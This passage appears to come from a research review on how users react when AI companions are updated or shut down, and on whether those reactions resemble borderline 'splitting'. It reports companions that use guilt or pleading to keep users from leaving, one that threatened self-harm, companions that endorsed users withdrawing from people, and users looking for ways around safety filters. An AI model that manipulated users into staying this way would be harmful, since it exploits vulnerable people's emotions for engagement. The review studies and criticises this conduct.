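The closest evidence on individuals concerns attachment anxiety, a lasting tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance in close relationships. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang surveyed 504 Chinese chatbot users in spring 2024. Participants rated their anxiety in close relationships, their emotional bond with the chatbot and signs of problematic use, such as trying and failing to cut down. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 and analysed the chat histories of 105 of them.

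| Study | What the researchers compared with attachment anxiety | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heng and Zhang | Emotional bond with the chatbot | 0.50 |
| Heng and Zhang | Problematic use | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | Emotional engagement with ChatGPT | 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues | Finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people | 0.44 |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of messages sent | 0.05 (not significant) |

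A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.5, differences in attachment anxiety statistically account for a quarter of the differences in bonding (0.5² = 0.25). These correlations are sizeable for psychology, and they come from research groups in two countries and involve different chatbots. Heng and Zhang's paper contains some careless errors. Its abstract gives the sample as 54, and its numbers of men and women add up to 509.

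Anxious users in the ChatGPT study felt more engaged without sending more messages, so a researcher who identified attached users by counting messages would miss many of them. In a sample of 100 messages from highly anxious users, 59 were requests for technical or homework help and 13 were self-expression. Anxious users also used more positive and more negative emotion words, with a correlation of about 0.3 for each. Someone who reads only forum posts could easily mistake this emotional way of writing for splitting.

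Both studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether anxiety led to the bond. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same point about loneliness, low self-esteem and depressive symptoms, which may come before heavy chatbot use or follow it. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists, one respondent noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed. In those patients, relapse may have caused the heavier use.

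Neither study observed a disruption. Someone can be very fond of a chatbot and still cope well when it changes.

The evidence on how vulnerable people use a chatbot over time is better, though it comes from a therapeutic chatbot. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. Anxiety symptoms fell by about 0.2 standard deviations among students who used Kai and rose by about as much in the other two groups. Students who were lonely, had little social support or were insecurely attached used Kai more and improved more. Very lonely students used it about twice as much as those who were not lonely.

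These students might lose the most if Kai disappeared, because it helped them most. But Shoshani and colleagues set out to measure how much the chatbot helped, and they excluded people with severe psychiatric disorders. Hudon, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, warn against assuming that findings about therapeutic chatbots apply to companions or general assistants. Kai leads users through exercises from established therapies, and licensed clinicians review signs of acute distress, but companion apps usually provide neither.

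### Why attachment anxiety is a poor stand-in

Attachment anxiety resembles the fear of abandonment in borderline personality disorder, but it is far more common. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 20% of adults have it. If 1–2% of adults have the disorder, they make up at most 5–10% of anxiously attached adults. Studies of attachment anxiety therefore mainly involve people without the disorder.

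Borderline personality disorder involves much more than fear of abandonment. *The potential use of artificial intelligence* (Szalai, 2020) describes an unstable identity, impulsive behaviour, black-and-white thinking and mistrust of other people's intentions. A person can worry constantly that a partner will leave and still have a steady sense of who they are and see both good and bad in the partner. Someone can also have the diagnosis without much fear of abandonment, because it requires only five of the nine criteria.

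Mistrust could even work against a bond with a chatbot. In the ChatGPT study, anxious users trusted the chatbot's information more than others did, while users high in attachment avoidance, or discomfort with closeness, trusted it less. About a third of participants scored above the middle of the group on both anxiety and avoidance. A person with borderline personality disorder might likewise want a companion's comfort but suspect its motives, like the patients who thought poorly of caring film characters. A score for attachment anxiety reflects only the desire for comfort.

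Related measures of personality overlap only partly with attachment anxiety. *When Alexithymia Matters* cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 3,339 participants that found a correlation of 0.36 between attachment anxiety and early maladaptive schemas. These schemas are lasting, painful ways of seeing oneself and other people, such as expecting everyone to leave. They are not the same as borderline traits, so the figure is only a rough guide to how those traits relate to attachment anxiety.

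A calculation shows how little the attachment studies can prove about borderline traits. Suppose that borderline traits have a correlation of 0.5 with attachment anxiety, and that attachment anxiety has a correlation of 0.5 with bonding, as Heng and Zhang found. The correlation between borderline traits and bonding could then be anywhere in the range

0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75,

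which is from −0.5 to 1. If attachment anxiety were the only link between the two, the correlation would be 0.25. Mistrust could push it lower, and chronic emptiness could push it higher.

### What therapists expect

In the first half of 2025, Liljedahl and colleagues interviewed 17 Swedish psychologists who treat the disorder, all with at least a year's experience of dialectical behaviour therapy. They asked the psychologists to imagine a chatbot as part of the treatment. The answers, including views on how patients might come to depend on a chatbot, are expectations, not observations of patients. Four of the 17 never used AI themselves.

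The psychologists liked the idea of a helper that never tires and is available when a therapist is not. They also worried that it might compete with the therapist and make patients dependent by reassuring them whenever they asked.

Reassurance can help or harm patients, depending on whether it helps them learn to cope alone. Someone who asks for help with a breathing exercise during a panic may learn to manage the next one without help. But if they ask for the tenth time that evening whether a friend still likes them, the answer will make them feel better for a few minutes and keep them from finding out that they could have coped without asking. Such repeated asking is called a safety behaviour, because the relief it brings keeps the anxiety going. The two kinds of request can look very similar, and the psychologists were unsure that a chatbot could tell them apart.

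If they are right, a companion that always reassures could become more important to people with the disorder than to most users, and losing it would then hurt them more. This is a plausible way the fifth prediction could be true, but it also applies to people who seek constant reassurance for other reasons, such as an anxiety disorder. The psychologist who conducted most of the interviews was also developing a therapeutic chatbot, which may have influenced the questions.

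### Design as a rival explanation

De Freitas proposes an explanation in which the user's personality matters less. He calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine features that other attachment figures offer only in part. A dog is always there and does not judge, but it can't tell its owner that their anger makes sense. A friend can, but isn't always available and may think the anger is unfair. An AI companion answers at any hour and usually takes the user's side. If these features produce strong attachment in people with a wide range of personalities, many users will grieve when a company changes their companion.

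De Freitas thinks companions also exploit the wish to look after others. He cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to end a conversation. One companion asked the user to remember that it existed only for them. These tactics kept people talking longer in a general-population sample, so they work on people without an unusual fear of abandonment.

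Several findings fit this explanation. The 320 people who imagined an update to their companion had not been selected for any disorder, yet those who imagined a colder companion expected to mourn it. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues include a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States, in which 50% of social chatbot users missed the chatbot after several days, compared with 35% overall. The design of social chatbots may explain the difference, but people who already want a relationship may also be more likely to choose them.

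A product's design cannot explain why its users react so differently. Soulmate's users lost the app in the same week, but some were disappointed while others were deeply distraught. Personality may account for some of this difference, as may loneliness and what else is happening in people's lives. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else. Losing the companion would leave that person without a confidant.

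A little research suggests that personality plays a role. *Personality Meets the Machine* found that openness and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions, both affected how intimate Chinese users felt with their companions. The study was probably small, since PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, which appears to describe it, reports 103 participants.

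Upbringing may matter too. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* reports that adolescents who had experienced more emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. This fits Linehan's model, in which caregivers' reactions to a child's feelings help cause borderline personality disorder. But emotional abuse also makes people anxious and lonely, which could explain the link, and the study did not measure loneliness or attachment style.

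### How to separate design from personality

An experiment could test both explanations at once. Researchers would first measure participants' borderline traits, then randomly assign them to one of two companions. One would always be available and always agree, while the other would keep limited hours and sometimes disagree. After several weeks, both companions would become colder in the same way, and participants would rate their mourning out of 100. The following averages are invented to show what each explanation predicts:

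| Explanation | Weak traits, limited companion | Weak traits, always available | Strong traits, limited companion | Strong traits, always available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design alone | 20 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Personality alone | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Both, independently | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Design matters more for people with strong traits | 20 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

The bottom row would fit with the relief patients felt in the Cyberball study when the other players favoured them. If constant attention suits people with strong borderline traits especially well, they might suffer most when it stops.

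Researchers should report the results with and without an adjustment for attachment. Borderline traits may make people more attached, and stronger attachment may make them mourn more. Adjusting for attachment would remove this part of the effect. The unadjusted result would show whether people with strong traits suffer more, which matters to a company or a clinician. The adjusted result would show whether they suffer more than other users who are equally attached, which is the fifth prediction.

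Users have to fill in the questionnaires before the disruption, because an update may itself make them anxious about the relationship. In a survey taken a week after an update, the most upset users might also be the most anxious, even if none of them had been anxious before.

Dependence on a chatbot is also difficult to measure separately from borderline traits. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used a scale on which users report whether they feel "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distances itself, and whether they could bear to lose access to it. Emptiness and fear of abandonment are both criteria for borderline personality disorder, so scores on this scale would tend to rise with borderline traits partly because it covers the same feelings as questionnaires for those traits.

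Such scales can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who described themselves as dependent on AI gave a median answer of only 2.5 out of 5 to the statement that they always needed chatbots to be available. A study relying on these questions could overstate dependence in people with borderline traits and understate it in everyone else.

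Researchers can reduce the problem by observing what people do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. At the end of the study, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. Saying goodbye is a crude sign of attachment, since some people do it out of politeness, but it does not depend on how participants interpret a question about emptiness. Researchers could also ask participants with the diagnosis whether the chatbot had become their "favourite person", in Stein and Johnson's sense.

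Researchers would struggle to justify making a companion turn cold towards people who may be at risk. It would be safer to recruit users after a company has announced a change but before it takes effect. One chance to do this is OpenAI's planned shutdown of the remaining versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, although the people who still use the model outside ChatGPT have more technical skill than most. Following them would show whether personality affects how strongly users of one model react, but it could not test the effect of a companion's design.

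### How many participants a study needs

Most surveys of chatbot users include too few people with the disorder to draw conclusions about them. If 1–2% of users have it, a survey of 1,000 unselected users would include about 10 to 20 people with the disorder. If 24% of them would miss their chatbot a lot, as in the Elon survey, that is only two to five people. The 320 people in the experiment with imagined updates probably included three to six with the disorder.

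With 10 cases and 990 other users, a difference would have to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 20 cases, it would have to be at least about 0.6. Researchers could easily miss a real but moderate difference, and a few unusual people could create a false one.

Measuring borderline traits by degree is much more efficient, because every participant contributes information. Suppose the true correlation between traits and mourning is 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

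((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 194 people.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the correlation. The 0.2027 is the correlation of 0.2 after a standard transformation, ½ ln((1 + 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2)), which makes its sampling error easier to calculate.

That number is enough only to detect the simple correlation. If adjusting for attachment halved the correlation to 0.1, the study would need about 780 people. Testing whether design matters more for people with strong traits would probably require even more people.

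A sample of 194 unselected users would also include only two to four people with the disorder, so the result would mostly describe people with mild traits. The relationship might differ at the severe end. For example, mourning might rise sharply only among people who meet most of the criteria, and a study of mild traits could miss that rise.

Researchers could deal with this by recruiting more people with strong traits, through clinics or by screening. *Association between pet ownership and mental health in university students* (2026) puts the share of university students with borderline symptoms at about 9.7%, and studied 346 such students. At that rate, screening 2,000 students would find about 194 with symptoms, though only some would use an AI companion. The researchers would still need clinical interviews to diagnose the disorder, and a comparison group of students who were just as attached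 to their companions but had few borderline traits.

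## Where the comparison with human relationships fails

Even a large study with good questionnaires would apply a theory about human relationships to a commercial product. A company can change an AI companion's personality overnight or restore an earlier version from a backup, which nobody can do with a friend or former partner. These differences could make ordinary users appear to be splitting, or hide splitting when it occurs.

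### The companion has really changed

In the typical clinical example, the patient's view changes much more than the other person does. A therapist who glances at her watch still cares about the patient as much as she did a minute earlier. An AI companion, however, may really be colder after an update, and a user who complains may be describing the change accurately. Do and colleagues found that users reacted worse to changes that removed or severely restricted what they relied on to continue the relationship. Users' reactions therefore seem to depend on the size of the change as well as on their own sensitivity.

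A defender of the clinical account can reply that it does not require the other person to stay the same. In the simulations by Story and colleagues, the other person's behaviour actually gets worse. The signs of splitting are how abruptly the opinion falls and how long it stays low after the behaviour has improved. A real update to an AI companion could likewise set off a disproportionate swing in a user's opinion of it.

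Updates are a good opportunity to test this because thousands of people receive the same new model at once, whereas no two patients see a therapist do exactly the same thing. If one user finds the companion a little dull and another finds it cruel, the new model alone cannot explain the difference. Researchers would still need to read both users' conversations, since the same model can behave differently when given different instructions and memories.

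### The company makes the decision

Unlike most people who leave a relationship, a chatbot that turns cold after an update has not made a decision, so its user can blame the company instead. Poonsiriwong and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab found that many users blame the company.

The researchers searched 307,717 Reddit posts. Two of the researchers first labelled a random sample of 500 posts, 50 of which were about the end or disruption of a relationship with a companion. A language model then selected 86,551 posts from the full set, but this number is a poor estimate of how many were about such losses. Of the 68 posts the model selected from the sample, 27 were irrelevant, and it selected 28% of the full set but only 14% of the sample. The findings are based on about 800 posts that the researchers analysed by hand.

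Many of these users distinguished the companion from themselves and from the model and platform that run it. One felt that a companion wanted a better memory "for her own sake". Another said that theirs had started on GPT and was now running in Kindroid. Some also distinguished their companion from the standard chatbot, and were frustrated when the standard one seemed to take over the conversation.

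This separation lets users think well of the companion while blaming the platform. One user wrote that an upgrade to Claude had "possessed" their AI soulmate, so she could no longer speak as herself. Others described companions trapped behind a safety layer.

A small minority of users saw the companion and the model as the same thing. One user with an "entire AI family" in GPT-4o concluded that the versions in GPT-5 would have the family's memories but would not be the same beings. Users who thought the companion itself had changed tended to look back on what they had lost instead of trying to restore it. That is closer to mourning than to contempt, although the researchers were not looking for devaluation.

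### Splitting or correct blame

Users who blame the company may still be splitting, keeping the companion all good by making the company all bad. Story and colleagues use excuses of this kind to explain why idealisation lasts. Some posts do describe the companion as a pure victim and the company as a pure villain. These posts also go beyond the facts, because a language model behind a filter is not a prisoner who wants to get out.

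If so, the user might swing between idealising and devaluing the company. In one of the #keep4o posts that Lai collected, a user thanked OpenAI for bringing GPT-4o back and wrote, "We are a family." If the same person had cursed OpenAI a week earlier, this would look like a switch from devaluation to idealisation, but Lai did not follow individual users.

The other reading is that these users are right to blame the company, since it made the change and the companion had no control over it. In the simulations by Story and colleagues, people who did not split also blamed outside causes when they had reliable information about them. Loving the companion and blaming the company can therefore result from idealisation or from accurate reasoning. One #keep4o post asked people not to hate GPT-5, saying that OpenAI's greed was not its fault.

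Most of these posts are better explained by users correctly blaming the company than by splitting, because the company's responsibility is usually documented and this explanation assumes nothing unusual about the user. Researchers could look for exceptions by asking users about the company's reasons and the old companion's faults. Users may be splitting if they can name no fault in the companion and no decent motive for the company. Someone who accepts that the company had to satisfy a regulator but thinks it did so badly has a mixed view of the company.

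### A third explanation for a cold reply

In the earlier calculation, an invented user thought the companion must be either good or bad, and two cold replies raised the probability of "bad" from 0.05 to 0.88. The calculation changes a great deal once the user also considers the company.

Suppose the user also knows that companies update their models, and gives "the company changed it" a starting probability of 0.30. The other two shrink in proportion, to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 for "good" and 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 for "bad". A companion that the company has changed gives a cold reply 60% of the time, as a bad one does, while a good one still does so 5% of the time. After two cold replies, the user multiplies each starting probability by the chance of two such replies:

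- good: 0.665 × 0.05² ≈ 0.0017
- bad: 0.035 × 0.6² = 0.0126
- the company changed it: 0.30 × 0.6² = 0.1080

Dividing each figure by their total, about 0.1223, gives the new probabilities. The table shows them after each reply:

| Cold replies in a row | Good | Bad | The company changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

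The same two replies that turned the first user against the companion now suggest that the company changed it. The probability of "bad" stays at about 0.10 however many more cold replies arrive, because a bad companion and a changed one are equally likely to give them.

The result depends heavily on how likely the user initially thinks it is that the company is responsible. If they gave this a probability of only 0.01, then after two cold replies they would give 0.75 to "bad" and 0.15 to the company. The clinical account could still apply to such a user. A person who takes a cancelled plan as a judgement on themselves might know that companies update chatbots and still give that explanation almost no weight.

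A user who considers the company's role can also trust a restored companion more easily. If they think the update caused the cold replies, they can disregard those replies once the old version is back. If they initially put the probability that the company was responsible at 0.30, their trust in the companion would return to about 0.85 at once (0.88 × 0.95 + 0.01). For a user who never considered the company, trust would still be 0.12.

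### Thousands of people lose it on the same day

An update to an AI companion can affect thousands of users in a day, whereas a break-up usually happens to one couple. The closest human parallel is probably a popular teacher leaving a school, since a whole class loses the teacher at once and each pupil knew them personally.

A shared loss should be harder to take as a personal rejection. Suppose the invented user reads that hundreds of others received cold replies the same morning. If such a report is 90% likely when the company has changed the companion and 10% likely otherwise, the probability of "bad" falls from 0.10 to 0.01. For the user who initially gave the company explanation a probability of only 0.01, the probability of "bad" falls from 0.75 to 0.34, and the company becomes the most likely explanation. Feeling singled out is a stronger sign of unusual sensitivity to rejection in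 someone who has read such reports than in someone who has never seen them.

The clinical account can be defended here too, because people can feel abandoned without thinking that anyone rejected them in particular. A pupil may know that a teacher is leaving the whole class for a better job and still desperately want the teacher to stay.

Users who lose the same chatbot also influence each other's posts. Lai describes how emotions from private conversations with GPT-4o became public testimony, memes and petitions. A user who would otherwise have written that the chatbot was worse today may, after reading other posts, write that the company has lobotomised it. Posts that repeat the same violent image therefore can't be counted as independent signs of splitting.

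### Copies, restoration and repeated repairs

Knox and colleagues point out that someone could copy an AI companion, or return it to an earlier state and so erase a quarrel, neither of which is possible in a human relationship. They worry that users might do this instead of learning to make up after a conflict, but their paper is conceptual and does not test whether users do.

However, a copy may not console someone who has lost a companion. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* cites research on owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO, who paid a firm to repair their own dog when they could have had a working replacement. The paper argues that a shared history can tie someone to one particular robot, so another of the same model cannot make up for its loss. In this respect, losing a companion can be much like losing a person.

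The hope of restoring a companion still affects what users do. In the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, users copied companions to other services, looked for ways around the safety filter, and asked one another how to bring back the old personality, often repeatedly.

Such persistence resembles the desperate efforts to avoid abandonment listed in the diagnostic criteria, but the software also gives people without the disorder reasons to persist. A former partner will probably stop answering after twenty calls, but a chatbot answers every time, and occasionally a reply may sound almost like the old companion. Companies have also brought companions back before, so users have some reason to hope. Poonsiriwong and colleagues attribute the repeated attempts to ambiguous loss, since these users do not know whether the relationship has ended.

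People who ended the relationship generally seemed to find it easier to move on. One user agreed rules with another AI assistant, including no last message and no replacement character, and kept to them. But people who choose to leave may already have begun to detach, so the choice itself may not be what helped. A married user who uninstalled an app because its fantasy world was taking up more and more of their time still wrote that they felt empty and broken.

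### A companion that always agrees

People learn to hold a mixed view of someone partly by being disappointed and finding that the relationship survives. An AI companion that is always warm gives them little practice at this. Knox and colleagues call this trait unconditional amiability and suggest that it could make users less tolerant of friction with other people.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. One participant had told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. Another turned to her companion more often because it would take her side against her boyfriend.

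Constant agreement complicates the first prediction, that users will see the companion as all good, because "always kind" may be an accurate description of a product that is never irritable. Constant agreement could also make later devaluation more severe. In the model of Story and colleagues, moderate, predictable behaviour strengthens the integrated view of a person, while an unusually extreme observation can bring back an all-or-nothing view. A companion that is consistently warm for a year and then turns cold might therefore provoke a sharp reversal even in someone who copes well with moody friends.

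The argument has limits, because not every companion is agreeable. Chen and Hiniker also found companions that insulted users or baited them into arguments. One participant argued with hers about turning every conversation sexual, but it kept doing so. Most users also have human relationships in which they can learn to cope with disappointment, so a companion that never disappoints them is unlikely to undo everything they have learned there.

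### Companions that beg users to stay

In the clinical account, the person with the disorder fears abandonment and tries desperately to prevent it. Some AI companions reverse these roles by pleading with the user not to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps each responded to 200 goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user and chatted briefly before each goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to prolong the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies, so companions do not have to behave this way.

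Most of the tactics had little to do with abandonment. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies, or roughly 8% of all replies on the five apps, implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. After the goodbye, participants sent an average of 0.2 more messages if the companion replied with a polite farewell, 0.9 if it begged them not to leave because it needed them, and 3.6 if it said it had one more thing to tell them. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment and guilt did not. Guilt might matter more to someone who had loved the companion for a year.

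In the longer relationships that Chen and Hiniker studied, the companions showed clearer signs of insecurity. One companion kept asking a participant whether she really loved it, and did not accept her assurances. When another participant said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. In one case, a companion threatened to harm itself when the user wanted to break up. That companion was based on a character from a book, so the role may explain some of its behaviour.

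De Freitas recommends that researchers measure users' wish to care for the companion separately from their need for comfort. Otherwise they could misjudge the third prediction, about urgent efforts to undo the loss. A user who is trying not to abandon a companion could answer a questionnaire in the same way as someone who fears being abandoned.

Human partners also plead, and their pleas can make anyone anxious about leaving. But an AI companion is the product of a company that earns more when the conversation continues.

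### Designing a better ending

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose four principles for endings that do less harm:

- **Closure:** the app makes clear that the relationship is ending, so users do not have to guess.
- **Restoration:** it gives users room to mourn and helps them get on with their lives. The idea comes from a model of grief in which people recover by moving back and forth between the two.
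- **Practice:** it labels role-play as a rehearsal for human relationships and always shows a way out.
- **Relatedness:** it encourages users to contact people they know, for instance by helping them write to a friend.

They also advise companies to introduce new models gradually, let users keep readable records of their conversations, and consider beforehand how users will interpret a change.

Nobody has tested these designs. One of them, in which the companion suggests ending the relationship, might be risky for people who fear abandonment. Someone who expects rejection could take the suggestion as proof that people leave them as soon as they start to do well. Letting users choose when to end the relationship would avoid this problem. The researchers also acknowledge that some users have no accepting community to return to, so a prompt to contact a friend may only remind them of that.

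### What rival explanations predict

Splitting is one of at least five possible explanations for users' reactions. The table sets out what each would lead one to expect:

| Explanation | Target of the feeling | Timing | If the companion returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | The companion, now seen as cruel or false, or the company if it takes all the blame | A sudden reversal, often while the companion is still there but seems to be withdrawing | Suspicion at first, then perhaps sudden adoration |
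| Ordinary grief | The lost companion, still loved and with its faults remembered | Strongest soon after the loss or the news of it, then fading unevenly | Relief, followed by the usual complaints |
| Ambiguous loss | The uncertainty about whether the companion is gone | Continues as long as the uncertainty does, and flares up with each new hope | Relief if the return seems complete and permanent, otherwise more searching |
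| Withdrawal from a habit | The missing activity more than any one companion | Within hours or days, especially at the usual times of use | Quick relief, though a similar chatbot would also help |
| Consumer anger | The company and its decision | When the company announces or imposes the change | Anger fades once users get back what they paid for |

The row on splitting follows from the clinical theories and the model of Story and colleagues. The row on consumer anger draws on psychological reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that someone has taken away. Lai uses this concept to interpret the #keep4o protests.

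These explanations can overlap. A user might grieve for the companion, demand a refund and miss the nightly chat. Blaming the platform while still loving the companion fits a combination of grief and consumer anger, and the repeated repairs fit ambiguous loss. Consumer anger cannot be the whole explanation, because Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app or brand.

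The protests before GPT-4o's second removal showed that timing is a weak test. Offering a similar chatbot would be more informative, because it should satisfy users who mainly miss the activity but do little for those who miss a particular companion.

Bringing back the old companion would be the best test of splitting, because the other explanations predict relief if the return is complete, while splitting predicts that some users will still distrust a companion that is as kind as before. Researchers would have to ask whether these users distrust the companion itself or only the company that runs it.

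### The risk of stigma

Comparing these users with people who have a psychiatric disorder could do harm, whether or not the comparison is accurate. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* warns that users may play down their grief because they expect others to judge them, which also hides it from researchers. They would have even more reason to keep quiet if a diagnosis became another way to dismiss them. Treating their distress as a symptom could also make it easier for a company to avoid explaining why it gave no notice of a change or shutdown.

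The comparison could also harm people with borderline personality disorder by encouraging a stereotype that they rage at chatbots. That stereotype would be unfair to the Reddit user who has the disorder and values an AI companion alongside human friends.

Such a stereotype would also be wrong about most of the people it was applied to. Suppose 2% of users have the disorder, and half of them turn sharply against their companion after an update, compared with 10% of other users. Among 1,000 users, 10 with the disorder and 98 without it would react this way. Only about 9% of those 108 people would have the disorder, even though the reaction is five times as common among people who have it.

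Avoiding the question could also harm patients. If people with strong borderline traits do suffer more when a companion changes, clinicians need to know so that they can ask patients about it and help them prepare. Researchers can reduce the risk of studying it by measuring traits only in people who agree to it, and by describing what users do instead of labelling them. "Could name no faults in the companion" is more precise and less insulting than "reacted like a borderline patient".

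Users' existing posts also need careful handling. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people who posted about losing a companion may not have expected to appear in academic research. For some, the companion was the only place they felt safe talking about their sexuality, gender or mental health. Losing it could be serious for them whether or not they had a disorder. A company can offer every user notice and a copy of their conversations without asking who has a diagnosis.
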